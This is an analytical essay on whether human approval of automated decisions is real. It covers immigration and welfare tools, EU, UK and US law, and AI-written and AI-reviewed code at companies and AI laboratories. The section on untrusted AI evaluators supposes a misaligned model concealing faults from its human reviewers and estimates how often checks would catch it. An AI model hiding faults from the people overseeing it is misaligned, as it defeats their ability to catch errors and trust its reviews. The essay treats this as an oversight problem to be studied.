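An organisation's procedures set the value of W, and some organisations impose it only on people who disagree with the machine. The UK Home Office has a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), which applies rules to migrants' records and recommends the next immigration action for an official to consider, which the official then accepts or rejects. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on training materials and other documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests. It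 reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

The explanation clearly adds work for an official who disagrees. The longer period for changes could make disagreeing harder or easier. It leaves a rejection open to second thoughts or pressure from others, but it also makes rejecting less risky because the official can undo a mistaken rejection.

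The Home Office describes the tool differently. In the *Decision notice* (2024) from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the department says that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections and that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until someone also enters the action in the main casework system. The Home Office adds that IPIC is not trained on data, and that it suggests which case to progress, not whether to grant an application or bail. The Commissioner accepted this account after reading the withheld material, but he was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret, not whether its officials' reviews met data protection law.

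Both accounts can be true, because officials can be free to reject a recommendation and still find accepting it less work. The second data entry gives them another chance to stop, though for those who have already decided it may be little more than typing. The Home Office also told the person who requested the documents that it checks a random sample of data from its rules every year. As described, this check tests the rules, not how carefully officials consider the results.

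Lawyers for migrants, quoted by Privacy International in connection with its complaint to a UK regulator, say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons, which is to be expected when the form doesn't ask for any. Without reasons, the file can't show whether the officials thought about the recommendation. Evidence of rubber-stamping would have to include how often officials reject recommendations and how often they accept ones that a careful reader would reject.

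### Clerks who rarely changed the result

Poland has published more about how often staff disagreed. In 2014 its government introduced a scoring system at job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the system assigned each unemployed person to one of three profiles using 24 pieces of information about them, and the profile determined the help they could apply for. Clerks could refuse the result, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

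Clerks kept the computer's profile mainly because they lacked time, according to AlgorithmWatch, but they also feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. They could blame the computer for a profile they kept, but had to defend any change they made. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category.

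Evidently, not all the clerks were convinced by the tool. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. These percentages count offices rather than decisions, and an office could call the tool useless without thinking its results were wrong. Still, the low override rate doesn't mean that clerks agreed with the tool 99% of the time.

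The override rate may also understate how much influence clerks had. They conducted the interview that produced much of the data, and had to match each person's answers to fixed options, such as the 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who disliked the likely result could have picked a different option without recording an override. AlgorithmWatch reports that practice varied between offices, and that some decisions may have been adjusted to suit the unemployed person. In many areas, though, the computer's result was effectively final.

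Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, argue that profiling also deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. This affects clerks' incentives too, because appeals expose wrong decisions, and without them a clerk is less likely to have to answer for accepting a bad result.

Officials don't always defer to a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied word-for-word transcripts of discussions among US child-welfare workers. The workers ignored risk scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they departed from a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on past records and particular risk factors. The workers still had to justify disagreeing, but they had a ready argument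 and colleagues to discuss it with, both of which a clerk working alone in a Polish job centre may have lacked.

### Blame for someone with little control

An AI screener can shield the approver from blame, but after a serious failure the approver can end up shielding the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish compares this to a human operator absorbing the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

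One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. An approver who sees a green tick for a test that never ran is in a similar position.

The two kinds of unfairness can occur in the same workplace. On an ordinary day, the colleague approves refund changes quickly because the evaluator's clean review is a good excuse. Then one change loses the shop a million dollars, and the managers find only one human's name on it. Fear of such blame might make approvers more careful, but only if they can act on it. With 2.5 minutes per item, the approvers in the earlier example can't read everything properly however much they fear blame, so they can only refuse to sign or approve work they haven't properly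 checked.

A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of who should answer for a decision. Courts and regulators in several countries have had to decide what else to consider.

### When a signature doesn't count as a decision

Most of their rules cover decisions about people, such as loans, jobs and benefits, and wouldn't apply to the refund code. They also tend to protect people against unfavourable decisions. Suppose the 1,000 items in the example are loan applications, and the evaluator rejects 135 and passes the other 865 to an approver. European data protection law is most relevant to the 135, which no person has looked at. If the approver signs the 865 without reading them, the lender may lose money, but the applicants have little to complain about. The legal disputes are therefore mostly about people who sign off on a machine's refusal or accusation, but they raise the same question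 of what counts as a real sign-off.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. Because the right applies only to solely automated decisions, a company has a reason to add a human signature whether or not the signer reviews the decision.

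The EU's data protection regulators anticipated rubber-stamping in guidelines they revised in 2018, which require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation that routinely applies a machine's results to people is still making automated decisions if nobody has a real influence on those results.

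Each part of that test calls for different evidence. A job description that gives the reviewer no power to change the result, or a record of managers reversing every override, would show a lack of authority. A lack of relevant training would count against competence. A reviewer whose screen showed only a score and two buttons can't have considered all the data. Under the UK regulator's guidance on AI, decisions may also count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is essential because a high approval rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping.

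The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 because the lender took the final step, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

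The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Under this ruling, evidence about outcomes therefore matters more than evidence about what a bank employee did. One would compare scores with final decisions over many applications and look for cases in which other information changed the result. The Court didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so one could argue over whether a lender that departs from the score in one case out of ten still relies on it strongly.

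Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software detected signs of fraud, and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. In a parallel case, the court also treated some automated measures by Ola, another taxi app, including deductions from drivers' earnings, as decisions under Article 22.

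The Uber ruling usefully required the company, not the driver, to show what its reviewers contributed. A driver can't know whether an employee opened the trip records or merely confirmed the software's suspicion. Uber can keep notes of which trips the employee examined, what innocent explanations they considered, and whether they asked the driver for one. If a company controls all the records but can't produce any such notes, a court can reasonably infer that its reviewers contributed little.

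### A law that names automation bias

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find the choice rather arbitrary, since overseers are prone to other biases too.

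Their more serious objection is to how the Act divides responsibility. The provider, which builds the system, must make awareness of automation bias possible. But the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, where workload and management also affect it. The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't give deployers the same explicit duty about automation bias.

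Awareness is also a weak requirement. A provider can easily show an inspector a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course, but neither would help an approver much with only 50 seconds per item. It is much harder to prove that the approver over-relied on the system. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, that requires some idea of what an unbiased person would have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows the correct answer.

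Some failures would still be easy to prove, such as a missing override function or an overseer with no training. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and these could be used to show that someone accepted results faster than they could have read them. Spending enough time on each item would not prove that a review was effective, though, because people in the circuit-board experiment did so and still missed defects.

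None of this applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, which would give inspectors more to check than a warning in a manual.

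### British and American rules

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

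Relevant evidence would include how much of the decision was already fixed when it reached the reviewer. If a profile had determined both the result and the reasons, and the reviewer added only their name, their involvement would be hard to call meaningful. A note from the reviewer that adds something the profile left out would suggest that their involvement was meaningful.

The Act also lets organisations make many more significant decisions without a person, though stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. In return, organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. This gives companies less reason to have someone sign off without checking, since they can admit that a decision was automatic and have a person review disputed cases. But that reviewer can rubber-stamp too, and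 people who don't know that something went wrong won't ask for a review.

In the United States, some of the most specific rules concern health insurers. Arizona's HB 2175, effective in July 2026, applies when a health plan wants to deny a claim or a request for advance approval as medically unnecessary. According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, a medical director must first review the denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. A similar California law, in force since 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care on those grounds.

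These laws reverse the incentive in IPIC. By Knight's account, the Arizona rule requires extra work to deny a claim, so a medical director who agrees with software that recommends denial has to do more than one who overrules it and lets the plan pay. If the law works, agreeing with the software's denial will no longer be the quicker choice, as it allegedly was for the Cigna doctors.

Hundreds of denials signed in the same minute would be good evidence that nobody had reviewed them individually. So would identical explanations for patients with different conditions, or no sign that the director had opened the medical file. But the word "solely" leaves a gap, because a director who glances at one line of the file has technically relied on something besides the recommendation.

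Knight adds that insurers can usually produce a log entry showing that someone looked at a case, but that far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation the person saw at the time. CureIS Healthcare, which sells software to health plans, produced the article, so it has an interest in making this gap seem large. The point is still sound, because if the patient's record or the insurer's rules have since changed, an auditor who sees only the current version can't judge whether the earlier approval was reasonable.

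### Whether oversight rules make things worse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore don't correct bad algorithms and even make them easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any objection by saying that a person makes the final decision. That person can also take the blame if something goes wrong, as in Elish's crumple zone.

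The experiments in earlier sections only partly support his first point, since people still caught some of the errors that the machine missed. His second point, that oversight rules encourage the use of bad tools, is plausible but harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools agencies would have rejected without the rules. Asked about IPIC, the Home Office said that the final decision always rests with the caseworker.

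One reply is that the policies failed because they required only a person, when they could have required the conditions that person needs. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, proposes that agencies test whether users can still detect errors after long exposure to a system, whether the task allows scrutiny under time pressure, and whether people can use their right to override in practice. An auditor could check much of this:

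- For authority, compare what happened to people who overrode the system with what happened to those who accepted its errors.
- For time, multiply the number of items by the minutes a proper review takes, and compare the result with the hours available. The six approvers in the example fail by a factor of four.
- For competence, give approvers items with known answers, including ones the system got wrong, and apply statistical tests to the results.

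Green's own proposal is close to this. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what agencies may do while that evidence is missing. Most current rules let an agency start using the tool as long as it assigns a person to supervise it, while Green would make the agency wait.

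A reviewer's competence may also be hard to audit when the system writes free text. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that a tool which estimates the risk of reoffending has a measurable error rate, but that there is often no agreed standard for a good summary of a witness statement. A summary can leave out something important even if every sentence in it is true. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until better evidence exists. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint about policing. An auditor could still test reviewers on summaries with some clear omissions planted in them, but catching those would be weaker evidence of competence than correctly judging cases with a definite answer.

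Even a perfect audit of the approvers would leave part of Green's objection unanswered, as the Polish system shows. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The scoring rules treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third profile, for which job centres offered little help. A clerk with plenty of time and no fear of a supervisor could have moved individual people out of that profile, but couldn't have changed the scoring rules or found the money to help those who stayed in it. The Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it used, so the court didn't have to decide whether the clerks' approvals were real. The government then moved to abolish the system by December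 2019.

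## Human approval of AI-reviewed code and research

Few of these laws apply to software, so most teams decide for themselves how much human approval their code needs. That decision matters more now that AI often both writes and reviews the code. At the online shop, one model could write the new refund code and another could review it. The colleague who merges the code might be the first person to read it, or might merge it without reading it.

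### Who can approve what

When a developer asks Copilot to create a pull request, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval, so someone else has to approve it. This makes sense because the person who requested the work usually wants it finished. But a developer can also have an AI tool write the code and then open the pull request in their own name. If the team requires only one approval and accepts Copilot's, the developer who wanted the change may be the only person involved.

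GitHub lets administrators limit which files Copilot may approve, so the shop could accept its approval for help pages but not for payment code. Copilot's approval also lapses when the developer makes further changes, so a last-minute cleanup needs a new approval.

GitHub writes in its manual that Copilot can comment on a change or approve it, but mentions no option for it to formally request changes. Even when a team lets Copilot approve changes, Copilot can apparently block one only by withholding its approval.

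An approver can't ask Copilot what a clean review covered, because Copilot doesn't receive replies to its comments. They can open the review session's log, which lists the tools Copilot used. From the log, they might learn that Copilot never looked up the customer complaint behind the refund change, but they won't necessarily learn whether it considered double clicks. GitHub says more than 12,000 organisations now run Copilot on all their pull requests, and few approvers are likely to open the log for every change.

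### What several AI reviewers still miss

In a post of 30 November, copied in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), GitHub describes a new version of Copilot that runs several AI reviewers on the same change and merges their findings. If each has a 60% chance of flagging a certain bug and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one of n reviewers flags it is:

1 − (1 − 0.6)ⁿ

That comes to 84% for two reviewers and 94% for three. But GitHub found that repeating the same model brings diminishing returns after the third run, because some bugs remain hard for a given model no matter how many times it runs. Mixing models from two companies helped a little. At $3 per pull request, the mixture found 66.2% of the critical bugs in GitHub's benchmark, compared with 61.3% for the better single model. One would expect a gain this small if the two models miss many of the same bugs.

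GitHub also published results from real pull requests for its three levels of review:

| Level | AI reviewers | Real issues found | Findings that were real | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 runs of one model | 57% | 69% | $0.19 | 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3 runs of a stronger model | 61% | 75% | $1.18 | 4 minutes |
| Max | 8 runs of three models | 67% | 73% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

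With Max's detection rate, 16 or 17 of the 50 defects in the example would reach the approver, instead of ten.

Even those rates may be too high. GitHub estimates them by comparing Copilot's findings with issues that other AI agents or people identified, so a bug that nobody noticed doesn't count as a miss. If people read less code, they identify fewer of the bugs that Copilot missed, and Copilot's measured detection rate goes up.

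Lite also uses voting, which suppresses any finding that too few of its AI reviewers made. In GitHub's worked example, three reviewers examine a change to a product catalogue. Requiring two votes removes a false alarm, but requiring all three also removes a correct report of a bug that two of them found, so an approver would see no comment about that bug.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens to human review. The researchers studied a mid-sized business-software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

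By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The researchers attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to the AI tools themselves. Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

The company filled the gap mainly with AI. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person other than the author reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Scaled to 1,000 pull requests at the start, those percentages imply roughly the following:

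| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Human review with a comment | 390 | 650 |
| Human approval without a comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No human review | 110 | 990 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but most of the additional work received a silent approval or no human review. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers may have had a fixed amount of time for careful review, like the six approvers who catch one defect a day no matter how much work arrives. Comments don't reliably show careful review, though, because a reviewer can read closely and approve silently, or write only "looks good".

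The study's figures on time are harder to interpret. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and drew about 9% more human comments. He and colleagues see this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with AI-written code. But the 20% is elapsed time, which includes waiting for busy colleagues, so reviewers may have spent little of it examining the code.

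Careful review also remained slow. Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first edit. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall completion time recovered because more changes bypassed this slower review, some of them through AI review and automatic approval.

### Two explanations for the flat figures

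Despite this, the share of pull requests that developers merged changed little, falling from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were more likely than usual to open a bug fix within a week, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by about as much, so they seem just to have been busier.

One explanation is that the review process remained effective. The AI reviewer may have taken over routine checking while people saved their comments for changes that needed them. The small fall in the merge rate fits this explanation, since the rate should have risen if reviewers had started to approve everything. However, some of the unmerged changes may be drafts that developers abandoned, which wastes little effort when AI writes them.

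The other explanation is that human approvers no longer distinguish good changes from bad ones, and that the figures can't show this. In the example of 1,000 items, a careful approver lets six defects through and one who signs everything lets ten through. If developers revert one in five of the defects that get through, losing human checking entirely would add less than one revert per 1,000 changes, which would be hard to notice among reverts made for other reasons.

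Bug fixes also grew faster than other work. At the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer's bug fixes had risen 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no access to the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones from AI-written code.

Human reviewers may also never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, in which case less human review would do little visible harm. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they acknowledge that their measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems. That conclusion about the code is fair, but the flat revert rate is nearly useless as evidence of whether approvers were reading the code, because it would be much the same either way.

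### Mixed evidence from other projects

Studies of other projects differ on whether people examine AI-written code more or less closely. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that people merge agents' pull requests faster on average than human-written ones, yet comment more on those from four of the five agents studied. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. But it also cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests get no review and that people often steer the agent instead of judging its code independently.

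The type of work probably explains some of the disagreement. Developers may give agents simple, well-defined tasks, which are quick to merge whoever writes the code. He et al. compared changes by the same author in the same month, which removes some but not all of the differences between tasks.

Projects do not automatically merge bots' changes after an AI review. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), bot-written pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were 21.5% less likely to be merged at any given moment than the comparison group without a Copilot review, while human-written ones were 4.2% more likely. So projects still treat the two differently, though a low merge rate can reflect neglect as well as careful rejection.

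Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield analysed AI projects at 224 organisations for *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). They found that people still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. People reviewed a much smaller share of the changes from 42 accounts that submitted work in bulk, under 30% in some periods.

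They also counted human comments per 1,000 lines in the code that people reviewed. By mid-2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. The researchers suggest that reviewers are paying less attention, but growth in the amount of code could also explain the drop. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code, which would have cut the rate to about 35% of its early-2024 level if the number of comments had stayed the same.

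### What AI developers say about their own reviews

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. One employee describes days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been working on.

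Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore, and that colleagues throughout the company increasingly depend on models even to see what is going on. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago, but now have to ask another copy of the model to read it.

Bodkin and colleagues conclude that the leading AI laboratories are moving away from human code review. They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, whose published scale of AI adoption places Anthropic at a step where automatic reviews check the work and people intervene only in exceptional cases. This is credible evidence of a trend because insiders are describing their own work, but a few remarks don't establish how much code goes unread. No leading laboratory publishes figures on how well its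 staff understand what AI produces.

Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that the AI completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can meet that definition without understanding the work they approve.

Rubber-stamping can cause more than ordinary bugs because some of the approved work goes into building the next model. If nobody notices a mistake in a training experiment, the resulting model may carry the flaw, and removing it may require expensive retraining. An AI laboratory may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, so a review left until just before release could come too late.

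### An oral exam for the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it. Their comprehension audit resembles the oral defence of a thesis and has six stages:

1. Auditors with the same level of expertise as the staff learn how the laboratory works. This requires access for months and permission to read its code and internal documents.
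2. They follow experiments, code changes and planned releases, and watch for warning signs such as a fall in human review.
3. They choose a contribution to examine, such as a change to how the laboratory trains a model. Some choices depend on importance or warning signs, and others are random.
4. They prepare questions and call the responsible team to a meeting at short notice. Team members explain the work without using AI to analyse it or produce answers, and the auditors grade them.
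5. A failure pauses every release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap in its understanding. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force meanwhile. Repeated failures can cost a unit its authority to release anything.
6. A review board looks for trends across audits, checks the auditors themselves and adjusts the grading.

The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process that led to it, and be reasonably familiar with the results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge. Each important question needs only one person on the team who can answer it.

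Sampling keeps the cost down. If a share r of contributions would fail and the auditors examine n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. Random audits are therefore likely to reveal a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss a single team that had stopped reading its code. These figures assume that auditors always recognise when a team doesn't understand its work.

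A team could pass and still have rubber-stamped the change, because the person who answers the questions may not be the one who approved it, and people can understand code well without noticing its fault. The shop's developers might explain every step of the refund process without considering what a double click would do. An approver who can't explain the code might still catch the double refund by running a test.

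Still, the audit would show whether anyone could have made an informed objection, which approval records can't show. It would also be harder to fake than a click. The proposal would ban punishing individuals in the hope of discouraging cramming, but a team that knows a failure will delay its release still has a strong reason to cram.

Nobody has tried such an audit at a leading laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, which would make a trial possible, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. The authors suggest starting with a pilot in which failures have no binding consequences. That would show whether different auditors give the same team the same grade, but not how teams behave when a release depends on the grade.

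### If the AI evaluator can't be trusted

Human approval matters most when the AI evaluator may be misaligned. An honest evaluator catches most ordinary defects, so the approver only has to catch the rest. If an evaluator deliberately doesn't report a fault, only the approver can catch it during the review.

The earlier figures show how much this changes. The evaluator misses 20% of ordinary defects, and a careful approver catches 40% of those. Suppose the approver would also catch 40% of the faults that a misaligned evaluator conceals:

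| What the approver does | Chance that an ordinary defect takes effect | Chance that a concealed fault takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 12% | 60% |
| Reads a random quarter | 18% | 90% |
| Reads nothing | 20% | 100% |

Reading everything prevents 8% of ordinary defects from taking effect, compared with 40% of concealed faults. The 40% figure may be too high, since a capable model could hide a fault where people rarely look. In the Claude Code study, testers blocked only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed.

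Even incomplete checking could deter or expose a model that repeatedly conceals faults. If the approver reads a random quarter of the changes and catches one in ten concealed faults overall, they have a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten such faults. The team could then stop relying on the evaluator and recheck earlier work. This works only if people investigate the faults they find and the model can't predict which changes they will read.

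A human reviewer is useful because they don't share the model's training or goals. A second model from another company offers some of the same benefit, but models from different companies make many of the same errors, and the second model could be misaligned too. Ordinary software tests have no goals of their own, but they catch only what somebody thought to test, and an AI may have written them.

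The person's independence also depends on what they look at. An approver who reads only the AI's summary of the refund change, or asks the same model whether the code is safe, is relying on the system they are supposed to check. A misaligned model could omit the fault from the summary as easily as from the review. To catch the double refund, the colleague would have to read the code themselves, or click the refund button twice in a test shop and check how much money is refunded.

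## Testing whether the human check still adds information

An approver can check an item thoroughly and still catch nothing that the evaluator missed. To find out whether the human check is worth having, a team needs to know how much it learns from the approver's decisions on items that the evaluator has already passed.

Statisticians call this quantity conditional mutual information and write it as I(Y; H | passed). Y is whether the item is defective or sound, and H is whether the human approves or rejects it. The quantity is the average amount by which knowing H reduces the uncertainty about Y among passed items. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If a share q of items is defective, the uncertainty about each item is:

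uncertainty(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

In the example, 10 of the 865 passed items are defective, which gives 0.091 bits. The figure is small because we can already be almost sure that any one passed item is sound.

Suppose an attentive approver rejects 24 of these items, 7 of them defective and 17 sound. Three of the 841 approved items are then defective, or 0.36%. The average uncertainty that remains is:

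(841/865) × uncertainty(3/841) + (24/865) × uncertainty(7/24) = 0.057 bits

The approver's decisions have therefore supplied 0.034 bits, or 37% of what there was left to learn. Two other approvers handle the same items. One rejects 24 at random, and the other approves everything:

| Approver | Defective items rejected | Sound items rejected | Approval rate | Defect rate after approval | Information gained |
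|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 7 | 17 | 97.2% | 0.36% | 0.034 bits |
| Rejects at random | 0.3 on average | 23.7 on average | 97.2% | 1.16% | 0 |
| Rejects nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.16% | 0 |

The attentive approver and the random one have the same approval rate, so nobody could tell them apart by it.

This score measures results rather than effort, so someone who reads carefully but never finds a missed defect also scores zero, even though they aren't rubber-stamping. It counts a trivial defect and a million-dollar one equally, and it would be above zero for an approver who reliably rejected sound items and approved defective ones. A team should therefore look at the defect rate after approval as well.

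*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI advice. An AI system's value on its own can be high while its marginal value, meaning what it adds to the information a person already has, is close to zero. The same is true of a human approver. An approver who would catch 35 of the 50 defects in unscreened work is skilled, but their approval adds nothing if the evaluator has already caught the same 35.

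People can even lose information that the AI supplied. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI predictions provided about 65% of the possible information value. People's own decisions provided about 15%, and their decisions with the AI's help provided only about 30%, so they lost much of what the AI gave them. An approver who sees only passed items can't cause this loss, because they can't undo a flag, and the worst they can do is send back sound work.

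### What everyday records can show

To calculate the information measure, a team needs to know which items were really defective. Most teams don't know this, so they look at signs that are easier to collect.

Approval rates are the easiest to collect but, as the attentive and random approvers show, they can't be used to tell whether anyone is reading. This includes the 97% rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. Override rates are more informative if the team has a separate estimate of how many defects the evaluator misses. If it misses ten in a day's 865 items, an approver who catches 40% of them has only a 0.6% chance of making no justified rejections, so a day with no overrides would be quite suspicious. If it misses only two, the same approver has a 36% chance of such a day.

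The accuracy of overrides does separate the attentive approver from the random one. The attentive approver is right in 29% of their rejections and the random one in about 1%. At the costs used earlier ($2,000 for a defect and $100 for a needless rejection), the attentive approver's 24 rejections prevent $14,000 of losses and cause $1,700 of delay. However, override accuracy leaves out the defects the approver missed, so someone who rejects one glaring fault a month and reads nothing else has a perfect record.

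Kasneci and Kasneci suggest looking at the quality of overrides together with how often reviewers escalate a case, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could change the outcome. The last matters if managers quietly reverse overrides. In its audit toolkit *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it. This log helps in judging the rejections, but it doesn't cover items the approver wrongly approved.

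Decision times can expose rubber-stamping but can't rule it out. If the fastest developer on the team needs three minutes to read the refund change, a colleague who approves it after ten seconds hasn't read it, unless they read it earlier. A team could find a realistic minimum by timing people who have to answer questions about the change afterwards. A longer time is only weak evidence of a careful check, since people in the circuit-board experiment who inspected boards after a robot took as long as those without one but found fewer defects.

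A more revealing test is whether an approver reacts to difficulty. Someone who reads the work should spend longer on a 900-line payment change than on a spelling correction, and should question it more often. If the times are the same, the approver is probably clicking the button without reading the code. But a long change also takes longer to scroll through, and a bug such as a double refund could be in a five-line change that looks easy, so the expected pattern is only weak evidence of careful reading.

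Comparing approvers with each other works best if the team assigns items at random, so that nobody gets easier work. A higher rejection rate may still just mean that someone is stricter. Faults found later are a better basis for comparison, but they accumulate slowly. With six approvers, each one receives about 33 defects that the AI missed in 20 working days. An attentive approver lets 10 of them through, and a rubber-stamper lets through all 33. If only one in five of those is later found, the team will see about two faults from the attentive approver and seven from the rubber-stamper, and chance could easily narrow that gap. The comparison also can't reveal rubber-stamping if all six approvers are doing it, because their results will be similar.

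A comment can show that somebody read the work if it mentions something specific, such as what happens to a refund when the payment provider is slow to respond. "Looks good" could apply to any change. One way to check a batch of comments is to remove the names and line numbers and ask a colleague to match each comment to its change. If the colleague does no better than guessing, the comments contain nothing specific to the code. If the colleague does better, the approver may have read the code, or may have pasted in a remark from an AI summary.

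An approver can also do better than chance without reading anything. Naito points out that overloaded reviewers may judge submissions by the sender's reputation or affiliation. Suppose newcomers wrote 100 of the 865 passed items, including four of the ten defective ones. An approver who rejects 24 newcomers' items at random will catch about one defect, so about 4% of those rejections are justified, more than three times the rate for random rejections across all passed items. These rejections do add information, but a simple automatic rule could have supplied it, and rejecting work because its author is new is unfair.

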